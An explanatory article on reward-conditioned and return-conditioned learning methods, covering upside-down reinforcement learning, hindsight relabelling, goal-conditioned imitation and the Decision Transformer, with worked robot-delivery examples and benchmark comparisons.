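# Asking for a high score: reward-conditioned and return-conditioned sequence models

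## What does it mean to imitate scored behaviour and ask for the best score?

Reward-conditioned and return-conditioned models are machine-learning systems that learn to act by imitating scored behaviour. During training, the model sees what someone did and a score for how well it turned out. Afterwards, a user enters a high score, and the model produces the behaviour that went with such scores in its training data. The idea took shape in 2019 under names such as upside-down reinforcement learning and reward-conditioned policies. It became widely known through the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that continues a sequence of states, actions and rewards much as a language model continues text. Related methods train language models on text marked good or bad, and robots on movements marked better or worse than usual. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes the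 structure that many of these methods share as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed."

### The vocabulary

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to collect reward. For example, a delivery robot is in some state at each step (its position, the time, its battery charge). It takes an action (turn left, wait) and receives a number, the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one attempt at the task. The return is the total reward of a trajectory, and the return-to-go is the total from a given step to the end.

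A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded data. It is often a mixture of sources, such as a few human operators, an old navigation program and some random wandering.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from such a record. It trains a model to predict the action taken in each recorded state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's standard weakness. Small prediction errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors compound. A cloned policy also picks up the faults of whoever produced the data. Cloning can still do well if most of the data come from an expert, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

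Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the subject, says the algorithm "must learn the best policy it can using this dataset." Often the recorded behaviour is not good enough to simply copy, and then the aim is to do better than it.

The traditional tools for this are value functions and dynamic programming. A value function estimates the expected return from a state. Dynamic programming computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. For example, the value of a street corner is the reward for driving the next block plus the value of the next corner, calculated backward from the destination. With these values, the robot can pick the action that leads to the most valuable place. The advantage of an action is how much higher its expected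 return is than the policy's average in that state.

These tools have strong theoretical support but a poor reputation in practice, at least when combined with large neural networks. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) called the resulting algorithms brittle, hard to tune and sensitive to seemingly harmless implementation details. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a known answer, is much less prone to these problems, which makes it appealing to seek high returns with supervised learning alone.

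### The recipe

1. Record behaviour, good and bad.
2. Score it.
3. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the score.
4. Supply a high score as input, and carry out the actions that the model predicts.

Return-conditioned training adds one input to behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning minimises −Σ log π(a | s), summed over every step in the data, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in state s. Return-conditioned training minimises −Σ log π(a | s, g), where g is the return that the trajectory achieved. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the last step, asking for the best score, as setting the reward to its maximum.

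Bad attempts are usable because every trajectory, once labelled with its score, is a correct example of how to get that score. Kumar, Peng and Levine put this observation at the centre of their paper. A delivery that took forty minutes, for example, correctly demonstrates how to take forty minutes, even though it is a poor demonstration of how to deliver quickly.

The score can be a return, a yes or no for success, a person's rating, or the advantage of each action. Kumar and colleagues found the advantage more effective than the return, though it requires a value function. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), a study of which ingredients such methods need, treats any outcome of a trajectory as a possible label, including a place the robot later reached.

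The target in step 4 is only an input. Nothing in the model checks whether it achieves the requested score, and a network can learn to produce outputs that depend little on the target. To guard against this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied a representation of the score into every intermediate layer of the network, which substantially improved their results. Emmons and colleagues only appended the outcome to the state, and they matched far more complex systems as long as they carefully tuned the network's size.

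### A hundred deliveries

Suppose the robot has made 100 deliveries, each with one decision, route A or route B, and success means arriving on time. It took route A 60 times and was on time 12 times. It took route B 40 times and was on time 20 times. Assume these rates, 20% and 50%, are the true ones.

Behaviour cloning reproduces the old mix of choices. The cloned robot takes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and it still arrives on time in 32% of deliveries.

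If we train the model with the label and ask for success, it chooses route B with probability 20/32, or 62.5%, provided it has learned the record accurately, because 20 of the 32 successful deliveries went by that route. Its success rate is then 0.375 × 20% + 0.625 × 50% = 38.75%. A robot that always took route B would succeed 50% of the time, so asking for the best score closes a little over a third of the gap between plain imitation and always choosing B.

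The shortfall arises because the model responds to the request with the same mix of actions found among the successful attempts, and 12 of those attempts took route A. The old policy chose route A so often that it produced many successes despite being a poor route. This is not a training error, and more data of the same kind would not remove the shortfall.

Repeating the process improves the policy further. If the robot uses its new policy to record a fresh batch of deliveries and conditions on success again, the probability of route B rises to about 81%. After a third round it reaches about 91%, with a success rate of 47%. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of problems, exact repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took. A route C that never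 appears in the first record therefore stays at probability zero. Each round also needs new attempts, which offline reinforcement learning rules out, so a fixed dataset normally allows only one round.

### Four uses for a score

Feeding the score to the model is one of several things a developer can do with it.

The simplest method is filtered behaviour cloning, which discards the low-scoring attempts and clones the rest. Emmons and colleagues used it as a baseline, keeping the top 10% of trajectories in simulated walking and kitchen tasks and only the successful ones in mazes. In the delivery record, filtering keeps 32 attempts, discards 68, and gives the same 62.5% for route B as conditioning. The two methods give the same result when the score is yes-or-no and the learner is perfect.

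They differ in how they treat the discarded attempts. A conditioned model also trains on the 68 late deliveries, labelled as failures, and may learn from them how to steer or brake. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, note that low-return trajectories can inform a model about high-return ones if the model is small and structured enough to generalise across returns. Conditioning also lets the user choose a level of performance, since one model covers every level in the data. However, the network has to represent bad policies as well as good ones, which Emmons and colleagues suggest is why their best networks were generally larger than those usual in imitation learning.

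A developer can also keep every attempt but give the better ones more weight. A common weight is the exponential of the return divided by a constant, the temperature. If an on-time delivery scores 1, a late one scores 0 and the temperature is 1, each success counts about 2.7 times as much as a failure. The robot then chooses route B 48% of the time and succeeds 34% of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces the relative weight of failures, but route B's share can only approach the 62.5% that filtering gives, because a success by route A still weighs as much as a success by route B. Weighting each action by its estimated value removes that limit. Route B has the higher average return, so a sharp enough weighting pushes its probability towards one. However, the developer must then estimate those values, which pure conditioning on returns doesn't require.

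The remaining option is to maximise, which means searching for the behaviour with the highest expected score. In the example, this means estimating 20% for route A and 50% for route B, then taking B every time. In longer tasks, it means using dynamic programming or adjusting the policy step by step to raise the return. Maximising reaches 50%, which the other methods do not reach in a single round.

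Maximising also relies much more on the estimates than conditioning does. If a 101st delivery goes by route C, which nobody had tried before, and arrives on time, a naive maximiser rates route C at 100% and always takes it. The conditioned model takes it once in 33 deliveries, because one of the 33 successes went that way. The difference matters a good deal if route C crosses a railway line that happened to be clear that time. Serious offline algorithms guard against this, mainly by being deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data. Conditioning has some of this caution built in, since it starts from how often people actually took each action.

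Conditioning on scores falls between copying people and optimising their approval. The model is trained only to imitate. Predicting a bad action under a bad score lowers the loss as much as predicting a good action under a good one, and no training step pushes the model towards higher-scoring actions. The evaluator (the person, program or learned model that assigns the scores) influences training only through the score labels. Under maximisation, every update moves the policy towards whatever the evaluator rates highly, including actions it rates highly by mistake.

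This middle position holds only for a single round of training, though. In the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, the robot acts with a target score, the program labels the new attempt with the score it achieved, the model retrains, the targets shift upwards, and the cycle repeats. Each training step is still imitation, but the loop as a whole is a search for higher scores, and Brun and Sun's proof shows how far such a search can go. A model conditioned once on old data stays close to the behaviour of the people who produced that data, but a hundred rounds on fresh data produce something much closer to a maximiser.

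### What decides whether it works

In the delivery example the scores were honest and plentiful, and the routes caused them. Real data can fail on each count.

Asking for a high score is more useful when the score reflects the action rather than luck. Route B gets its label because it is the better route. If punctuality had depended mostly on that day's traffic, the model would still have tied the label to whatever the robot happened to do, but asking for punctuality would not make the traffic lighter. This is why the main guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove for return conditioning assumes that the results of actions are nearly deterministic.

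A user can request a score that the data do not contain, such as a delivery time that no recorded trip achieved. The model will still output an action, but its training does little to determine which one. Any guarantee that the action suits the requested return weakens as that return becomes rarer in the data, and disappears when the return never occurs.

The score may not measure what the user wants. A robot that throws parcels over the fence may be on time more often than one that waits at the door, so a model trained on arrival times will learn to throw them. Developers often introduce this kind of mismatch on purpose by choosing a convenient criterion, such as counting only returns above some threshold as successes. Russo shows that such a substitute can produce a larger improvement than the faithful score, because it separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. If the threshold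 is too high, however, the conditioned policy can end up worse than the behaviour it was copying.

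## How does relabelling past attempts turn failures into lessons?

Suppose a delivery robot is sent to the bakery but ends up at the pharmacy. The delivery failed, but the trip is still an accurate record of how to get to the pharmacy. Hindsight relabelling uses that record by replacing the intended outcome with the one the attempt reached. Return conditioning, which grew out of earlier work on places and goals, does the same with scores. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace the observation about failed attempts to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling.

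### Hindsight Experience Replay

The idea became popular in 2017, when a team at OpenAI used it to deal with sparse rewards. A reward is sparse if the program receives it only on success, which an untrained program almost never achieves. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simple game. The state is a row of zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the goal is to reach a randomly chosen target row. The program receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the target. A row of 40 digits has about a trillion possible settings, so an untrained program will almost never receive any other reward.

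Their method works as follows:

1. Pick a goal and let the current policy, which takes the goal as an input, attempt it.
2. Store each step of the attempt in a replay buffer (a memory of past experience), along with the original goal and the reward.
3. Choose one or more goals that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. Store each step again with each of these goals, and recompute the reward as if the robot had been aiming there all along.
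4. Draw random steps from the buffer, train on them with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and start again.

Step 3 is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot takes, but not how the world responds to them. But the algorithm in step 4 has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

Hindsight Experience Replay still learns a value function. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Training pushes each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

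Q(s, a, g) ≈ r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This is dynamic programming. Relabelling changes the data to include some successes to work backward from, but the learner still tries to maximise reward.

In the digit-flipping game, a standard algorithm called DQN could handle rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The team also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The underlying algorithm solved none of these three tasks until relabelling was added, and then it solved all of them almost perfectly, although for lifting the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling worked best when each step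 was given four or eight substitute goals, taken from states later in the same attempt.

An alternative to relabelling is a more informative reward, such as one based on the distance between the box and its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, but the arm solved none of the tasks with them. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, presumably because clumsy early pushes lowered its reward. The researchers also moved the lifting policy from simulation to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the observed positions. *GCHR* (2025), a more recent method for reaching goals, starts from data relabelled in the same way.

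### Act, relabel, imitate

If a relabelled attempt is a correct demonstration, perhaps the learner can copy it. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with goal-conditioned supervised learning, which has no value function. The robot attempts a goal with its current policy. The program relabels the attempt with the states it reached, adds it to the data, and trains the policy to predict the recorded actions. The cycle then repeats. The first policy behaves randomly, and the method uses no expert demonstrations.

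One attempt yields many examples, because any later state can serve as the goal for any earlier action. For an action a at time t, the label is the state h steps later, together with the number h. Training maximises the sum of

log π(a | s, g, h)

over all such combinations, where g is the state the robot reached h steps later. An attempt of 50 steps gives 1,225 examples.

Whether these are good examples depends on what counts as success. Ghosh and colleagues define success as being at the goal when time runs out, with no bonus for arriving early. By that definition, a robot that circles the block three times before stopping at the pharmacy has given a valid demonstration of getting there, though not of getting there quickly. The method could therefore learn roundabout routes, but in their experiments it learned fairly direct ones. They suspect this is because a single network has to serve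 all time limits.

They prove that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, perfect imitation of the relabelled data gives the best possible goal-reaching policy. The data must include every action in every situation. For environments in general, they prove a weaker result:

J(π) ≥ J_imitation(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

J(π) is the probability that the policy reaches the goals requested, J_imitation is the training objective, T is the length of an attempt, and C is a constant. α measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Better imitation raises a lower bound on the robot's performance, provided that the policy doesn't change too much at once. Performance can still fall while the bound rises.

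Ghosh and colleagues tested their imitation method on five simulated tasks: navigating rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and turning an object with a robotic hand. They compared it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, and with a more modern version of Hindsight Experience Replay, which is value-based. Imitation did much better than both on pushing and on the robotic hand, slightly better on landing, and slightly worse than PPO on the door. It was also less sensitive to its settings than Hindsight Experience Replay.

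Learning was much slower when the researchers trained only on data from a fixed policy instead of repeating the cycle. The method also has no deliberate way to explore, so it depends on randomness in its actions to reach new places.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Upside-down reinforcement learning replaces the destination with a return and a time limit. A value function takes in actions and predicts reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposes swapping the two, so that the model takes in the desired reward and outputs the action. He calls this input a command, of the form "get so much reward within so much time."

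Any stretch of past behaviour is an example of obeying some command. If a robot collected 7 points between step 20 and step 50, its action at step 20 is an example of how to begin getting 7 points in 30 steps. A single attempt of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Schmidhuber also proposed commands to get *more than* some amount, which a model can learn from the same data because a stretch that earned 7 points is also an example of earning more than 3.5.

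Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They call the model a behaviour function. In a small world, it is just a matter of counting:

B(a | s, R, H) = N(a, s, R, H) / N(s, R, H)

The denominator is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last H steps and earn a return of R. The numerator is the number of those stretches that begin with action a.

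One of their examples shows why the command needs a time limit. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only action loses 1 point. The other action earns 1 point and ends the attempt. If the command is to get 1 point in one step, the right choice is the action that earns 1, but if the command is to get 1 point in two steps, the right choice is the action that earns 2.

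Larger problems have too many states and returns to count, so a neural network learns the behaviour function instead. The full algorithm has five parts.

1. *Warm up.* The program records some attempts with random actions. For a spacecraft-landing task called LunarLander, the tuned version used 50.

2. *Keep the best.* The replay buffer holds a fixed number of attempts, 600 for LunarLander, and drops the lowest-scoring ones as better ones arrive. This selection is one of the two places where the algorithm pushes towards high returns.

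3. *Train.* The program picks a random attempt and a random step in it. The network learns to predict the action at that step from the state, the return-to-go and the number of steps remaining. Srivastava and colleagues used only stretches that run to the end of the attempt, which gives up most of Schmidhuber's half a million examples but suits tasks in which only the final total matters.

4. *Draw new commands.* This is the other source of pressure towards high returns. The program takes the highest-scoring attempts in the buffer, 100 of them for LunarLander, and computes the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns. It then draws a desired return at random between M and M + S, and sets the desired time to the average length of those attempts. If the best attempts average 100 points with a standard deviation of 16, for example, the next commands ask for between 100 and 116.

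5. *Act.* The model follows these commands for a batch of new attempts, and the program updates the command after every step. If the command was 110 points in 220 steps and the first action earns 3, the next command is 107 points in 219 steps. The new attempts go into the buffer with the returns they actually achieved, and the cycle returns to part 3.

The commands set targets only slightly above what the model has already achieved. When the model exceeds its previous best, through generalisation or chance, the buffer gains a better attempt and the next commands set higher targets.

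### The first experiments

Srivastava and colleagues compared this algorithm with five established ones on four tasks, with 20 independent runs each. They tuned every algorithm's settings. They used DQN and A2C as baselines on tasks with a few discrete actions, and TRPO, PPO and DDPG on tasks with continuous actions.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
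|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 200 | Above 200, similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| Dodging fireballs in the game Doom (TakeCover) | 750 | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimming with a three-link robot (Swimmer) | 360 | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| Balancing a double pendulum on a cart | 9,100 | Most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but much more slowly than the baselines, and some failed |

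These are respectable results for a new method, but the tasks were already solved problems and the baselines were no longer the strongest available.

The researchers also tested sparse rewards by withholding all reward until the last step of each attempt and then giving the total. Most of the baselines became unstable, slowed down severely or failed. On LunarLander, the only baseline that still did well was a version of A2C that looked 20 steps ahead, and it worked with very few of the settings they tried. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance, and it even improved on the pendulum. This makes sense because its training label is the total reward over the rest of the attempt, so the timing of rewards matters much less. A value function has to pass the final reward back through hundreds of estimates. However, the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because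 only LunarLander got a new search for settings. On the other tasks, every algorithm kept the settings tuned for ordinary rewards.

They also checked whether the trained models acted differently when given different commands or had just learned one good way to act. For one LunarLander model, the correlation between the return requested and the return obtained was about 0.98. But a model trained on the sparse version scored above 200 for almost any requested return, while another that differed only in its random seed followed its commands closely. A good score is not enough to show that a model is following its commands.

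### Advantages as labels

Kumar and colleagues developed reward-conditioned policies at about the same time, and their version with returns as labels is very similar. For the version with advantages as labels, they estimate each advantage as the return-to-go minus the value of the state:

A = (reward from this step onward) − V(s)

A robot that starts a delivery next door to the customer gets a good score whichever way it turns, so a return label makes every action on that trip look good. The value function predicts a good score from that position, and subtracting this prediction from the return leaves only the part that the robot's choices might explain.

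Their derivation also separates the two parts of the loop, imitating and raising the target. They look for the policy with the highest return that stays close to the recorded behaviour. The solution keeps the behaviour that goes with each return and changes only how often the policy aims for that return, in proportion to exp(return / β), where the constant β controls how strongly high returns are favoured.

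On LunarLander, the advantage version scored 238, compared with about 150 for the first published version of upside-down reinforcement learning. Implementation explains part of that gap, since Srivastava and colleagues' revised algorithm later passed 200 on the same task. Advantage labels outperformed return labels on every benchmark and did about as well as PPO or better, but fell short of the best reinforcement learning methods.

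The difference was clearer when Kumar and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset from a mediocre policy. Training with return labels worked about as well as behaviour cloning, while training with advantage labels produced a better policy than the one that had generated the data. So in that test the benefit came from the label that needs a value function, which these methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

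Srivastava and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the weaker version does worse. It trains on the return-to-go, which shrinks as an attempt proceeds, but it keeps the target fixed when acting. Late in an attempt, the network therefore receives a combination of state and target that it rarely saw in training.

### When relabelling makes a policy worse

All of these methods mix attempts that the policy made while pursuing different goals. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this mixing can seriously harm performance, even with unlimited data and a perfect learner.

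Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction. Turning left takes it to the bakery 80% of the time, but diversions send it to the pharmacy the other 20%. Turning right does the reverse. The robot already follows the best policy, turning left for the bakery and right for the pharmacy, so it succeeds 80% of the time at both. Customers ask for the bakery nine times as often as the pharmacy.

In 100 trips, the robot turns left 90 times and right 10 times. It reaches the pharmacy 26 times, 18 after a left turn and 8 after a right. Relabelling treats all 26 trips as demonstrations of how to reach the pharmacy. After training on them, the robot therefore turns left on 69% of pharmacy requests, and its success rate on those requests drops from 80% to 38%. Its success rate on bakery requests falls only slightly, to 78%. If the robot collects new data with this policy and retrains, its pharmacy success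 rate falls again, to 31%.

The problem is that relabelling discards the information about what the robot was trying to do. Eysenbach and colleagues describe training as two steps. The averaging step merges the policies for all goals into one, β(a | s), weighted by how often the robot was pursuing each goal in that state. The improvement step then reweights this average by how likely each action is to reach the goal e:

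π_new(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) · β(a | s)

The improvement step always helps, but it starts from the average policy rather than the policy for a given goal. If the average policy is bad enough for that goal, the improvement doesn't make up for the worse starting point. In the example, a right turn is four times as likely as a left turn to reach the pharmacy, but the robot turned left nine times as often as right.

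This also explains why the result is consistent with the guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues. Their bound loosens as more of the data needs relabelling, and it does not guarantee that each round improves on the last. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that upside-down reinforcement learning has the same weakness when actions have random results.

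The correction is to divide the average back out. Alongside the relabelled policy, the program trains an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy π_N that ignores goals. It then acts according to

π_corrected(a | s, e) ∝ [π_new(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)] · π_old(a | s, e)

For the pharmacy, the ratios are 0.69/0.90 for a left turn and 0.31/0.10 for a right turn. They stand at one to four, which matches the true success rates of 20% and 80%. The robot applies these ratios to its old pharmacy policy, which always turned right, so it keeps turning right. The proof that repeated rounds approach the best policy also requires discarding attempts that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or much less likely to produce, but Eysenbach and colleagues found they could skip this step in practice.

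It is less clear how often the problem arises. On Ghosh and colleagues' five tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the mix of actions in those tasks, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the mix of goals, it was 62%. They suspect that the original benchmarks were accidentally easy because their data were evenly spread. Averaging is harmless if different goals take the robot through different states, and it can help if the goals call for similar actions. It does the most damage when goals call for conflicting actions in the same states and some goals are much rarer than others, which is probably common in real use.

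A developer who cares about only one outcome can fix this more simply by requesting only that outcome when collecting data, which leaves nothing to average over. This is why repeatedly conditioning on punctual arrival improved the delivery robot in the earlier example of routes A and B. The algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues probably gets some of the same protection, because its commands cluster near the best returns so far.

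### What came afterwards

Later work has extended both the commands and the model's outputs. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained models to follow commands for more than, less than or exactly a given return. The models learned all three in a six-choice game and a pole-balancing task. Ashley and colleagues acknowledge that such methods still had difficulty matching other methods when they had to collect their own data, and had done best on fixed datasets.

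Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, trained a network that takes a desired return and outputs an entire policy, in the form of all the weights of a second, smaller network that chooses the actions. The program tries out each generated policy, labels it with the return it achieved, and trains the generator to reproduce those weights when given that return as a command. Unlike GoGePo, an earlier system of this kind, it doesn't need a separate network to evaluate the policies. It matched GoGePo on a hopping robot, with a return of about 2,070, and came close on Swimmer, with 300 against 320. Its results varied more between runs, and it learned more slowly on some tasks.

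Averaging can be a problem here too. If two very different policies earned the same return, the generator learns to output a policy between them, which may not work at all even if both of them do. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this happen. Their explanation is that the generator's initial weights confine it to one family of similar networks, so the policies it averages are already alike.

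## How does the Decision Transformer work, and how well does it do?

The return-conditioned methods of 2019 mostly gathered their own data in repeated rounds. When Kumar and colleagues tried theirs on a fixed dataset, return labels alone did about as well as behaviour cloning. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues at Berkeley, Facebook and Google got much better results from fixed data by changing the network. They treated a recorded trajectory like text and trained a small GPT, the type of network behind OpenAI's language models, to continue it. Their system has no value function, does no dynamic programming and collects no new data during training.

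### From a trajectory to a prediction

GPT is a transformer, a network that takes in a sequence of items, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. In a language model, the tokens are pieces of words. The Decision Transformer has three tokens per time step: the return-to-go R, the state s and the action a.

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

Chen and colleagues give the model the return-to-go instead of the reward because a reward measures what has already happened, and the user wants to specify what should happen next. The return-to-go comes before the action in the sequence, so the predicted action can depend on it.

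The network reads the last K steps as 3K tokens: a return, a state and an action for each step. K was 20 for walking robots and 30 for most video games. A separate learned linear layer for each kind of token converts it into a vector of 128 numbers, but if the state is an image, a convolutional network converts it instead. The program then adds a learned vector for the time step to all three of that step's tokens. This vector is a rough substitute for the time limit in the commands of upside-down reinforcement learning.

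The network then combines information across tokens through attention. Each token i produces three new vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ (which has nothing to do with a value function). The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Both sums cover only token i and the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. Without it, the network could copy the recorded action, which comes right after the state, instead of learning to predict it. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, however early in the window it comes. The network can therefore link an action directly to an event many steps away, whereas dynamic programming has to pass the information back one step at a time.

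After several layers of attention (three for the robots, six for the games), a final layer predicts the action from the vector at each state token. For button presses and other discrete actions, training minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | the last K returns-to-go and states, and the actions between them)

This is the earlier return-conditioned loss with a history added. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The network then outputs a single action instead of a probability for each option, and that action is roughly the average of the recorded actions that followed similar histories. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this didn't improve performance, so the loss covers only actions.

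### Acting on a target

To run the model, the user chooses a target return, and the program alternates between predicting an action and updating the target. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for every minute on the road. A user who wants a delivery in twelve minutes would ask for a return of −12.

| Step | Tokens that the network receives | Predicted action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12, depot | north | −3 |
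| 2 | −12, depot, north, −9, market | east | −5 |
| 3 | −12, depot, north, −9, market, east, −4, bridge | north | −4 |

As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the program subtracts each reward from the target. The first block takes three minutes, so the new target is −12 − (−3) = −9. Roadworks make the second block take five minutes, which leaves a target of −4. On a trip longer than K steps, the oldest tokens drop out of the window.

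Each return-to-go in training is the reward that actually followed, whereas in use it is only the part of the requested return not yet received. If no recorded trip got from the bridge to the customer in under six minutes, the third row contains a combination that never occurred in training, and nothing in the loop detects this.

Choosing the target return therefore takes some care. Chen and colleagues based it on expert performance for most of the robots, but half of expert performance worked better for HalfCheetah because its data contained lower returns. For the games, they used either the highest return in the data or about five times as much. The returns they obtained were highly correlated with the returns they requested, and matched them almost exactly on Pong and two of the robots.

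The achieved score does not always follow the requested score this smoothly. Emmons and colleagues trained their own return-conditioned network on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking data. Asking for a score of 100 produced about 70, while asking for 110 produced about 105. The network imitated one group of trajectories or the other instead of performing at a level in between.

### The results in 2021

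The main competing method was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns a value function from the fixed dataset and lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer does not need this pessimism because it never optimises a learned value function.

The experiments on Atari video games used 500,000 steps of play, 1% of what another program had recorded while learning. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. The table also shows results for behaviour cloning, using the same network without return tokens, trained on either all of the data or only the best 10%.

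| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer's win on Breakout is somewhat uncertain because its score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 97.5. On Qbert, it did no better than behavior cloning without a target return, and on Seaquest every method scored a tiny fraction of the human level.

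The robot data came from D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets. Three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, have to move forward. Each robot has a "medium" dataset from a policy about a third as good as an expert, a "medium-replay" dataset with everything recorded while training a policy to that level, and a "medium-expert" dataset that adds expert attempts to the medium ones. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

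The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL depended on scores that Chen and colleagues had copied from CQL's original paper. Emmons and colleagues point out that those scores are not comparable, because they came from an earlier release of D4RL with faults that a later release fixed. When they reran CQL on the later release, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets, about six points above the Decision Transformer.

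The Key-to-Door task tests whether a method can connect an action to a much later reward. The player starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room and enters a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 trajectories of random play, which succeeds about 3% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%. But cloning only the successful trajectories did as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%.

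They also withheld all rewards in the Hopper data until the last step and then gave the total, much as Srivastava and colleagues had done.

| Hopper dataset | Decision Transformer, normal → delayed | CQL, normal → delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67.6 → 60.7 | 58.0 → 5.2 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 → 78.5 | 48.6 → 2.0 |
| Medium-expert | 107.6 → 107.3 | 111.0 → 9.0 |

This test is harder for a value function than an ordinary sparse reward. The final reward depends on everything the robot did earlier, which the last state doesn't reveal, so a value function that takes only the current state can't predict it properly. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. CQL also did much better in their rerun of the test, scoring 74 on the medium data and 83 on medium-replay. It lost more than half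 of its normal score only on medium-expert, where it fell from 110 to 42.

Another experiment removed the history by setting K to 1. The Breakout score dropped from 267.5 to 73.9, and Pong from 106.1 to 2.5. This is surprising because each state already included several recent frames, which is usually enough for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which policy it is imitating. The Atari data come from a program at many stages of learning, and a few seconds of play may show whether a beginner or a skilled version was playing. On the D4RL robots, Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit from including the history.

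### How much of this is filtered imitation?

The Key-to-Door result suggests that the Decision Transformer might just be a complicated way to copy the best attempts. Chen and colleagues tested this by cloning only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of each dataset, ranked by return. They used eight D4RL datasets, the medium and medium-replay data for each of three walking robots and a reaching arm. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and cloning everything averaged 39.5. So when data was plentiful, the return tokens helped about as much as discarding the 90% of the data with the lowest returns.

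The small Atari datasets gave the opposite result. Keeping the best 10% leaves about 50,000 steps, and cloning them produced very poor play. The three imitation methods in the Atari table use the same network, so comparing them shows roughly where the improvement comes from. On Pong, cloning the best 10% scores 2.5, cloning all of the data scores 85.2, and adding the return label raises the score to 106.1. On Breakout, the extra data add about 110 points and the label about 129.

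As with the late deliveries, poor trajectories can still teach basic skills. A beginner's games show what the ball looks like and how the paddle responds to the controls, and a network that learns from images needs many examples of both. Cloning all the games also teaches these basics, but it copies the beginner's mistakes, which the return label is meant to prevent. The label worked as intended on Breakout and probably on Pong, but not on Qbert.

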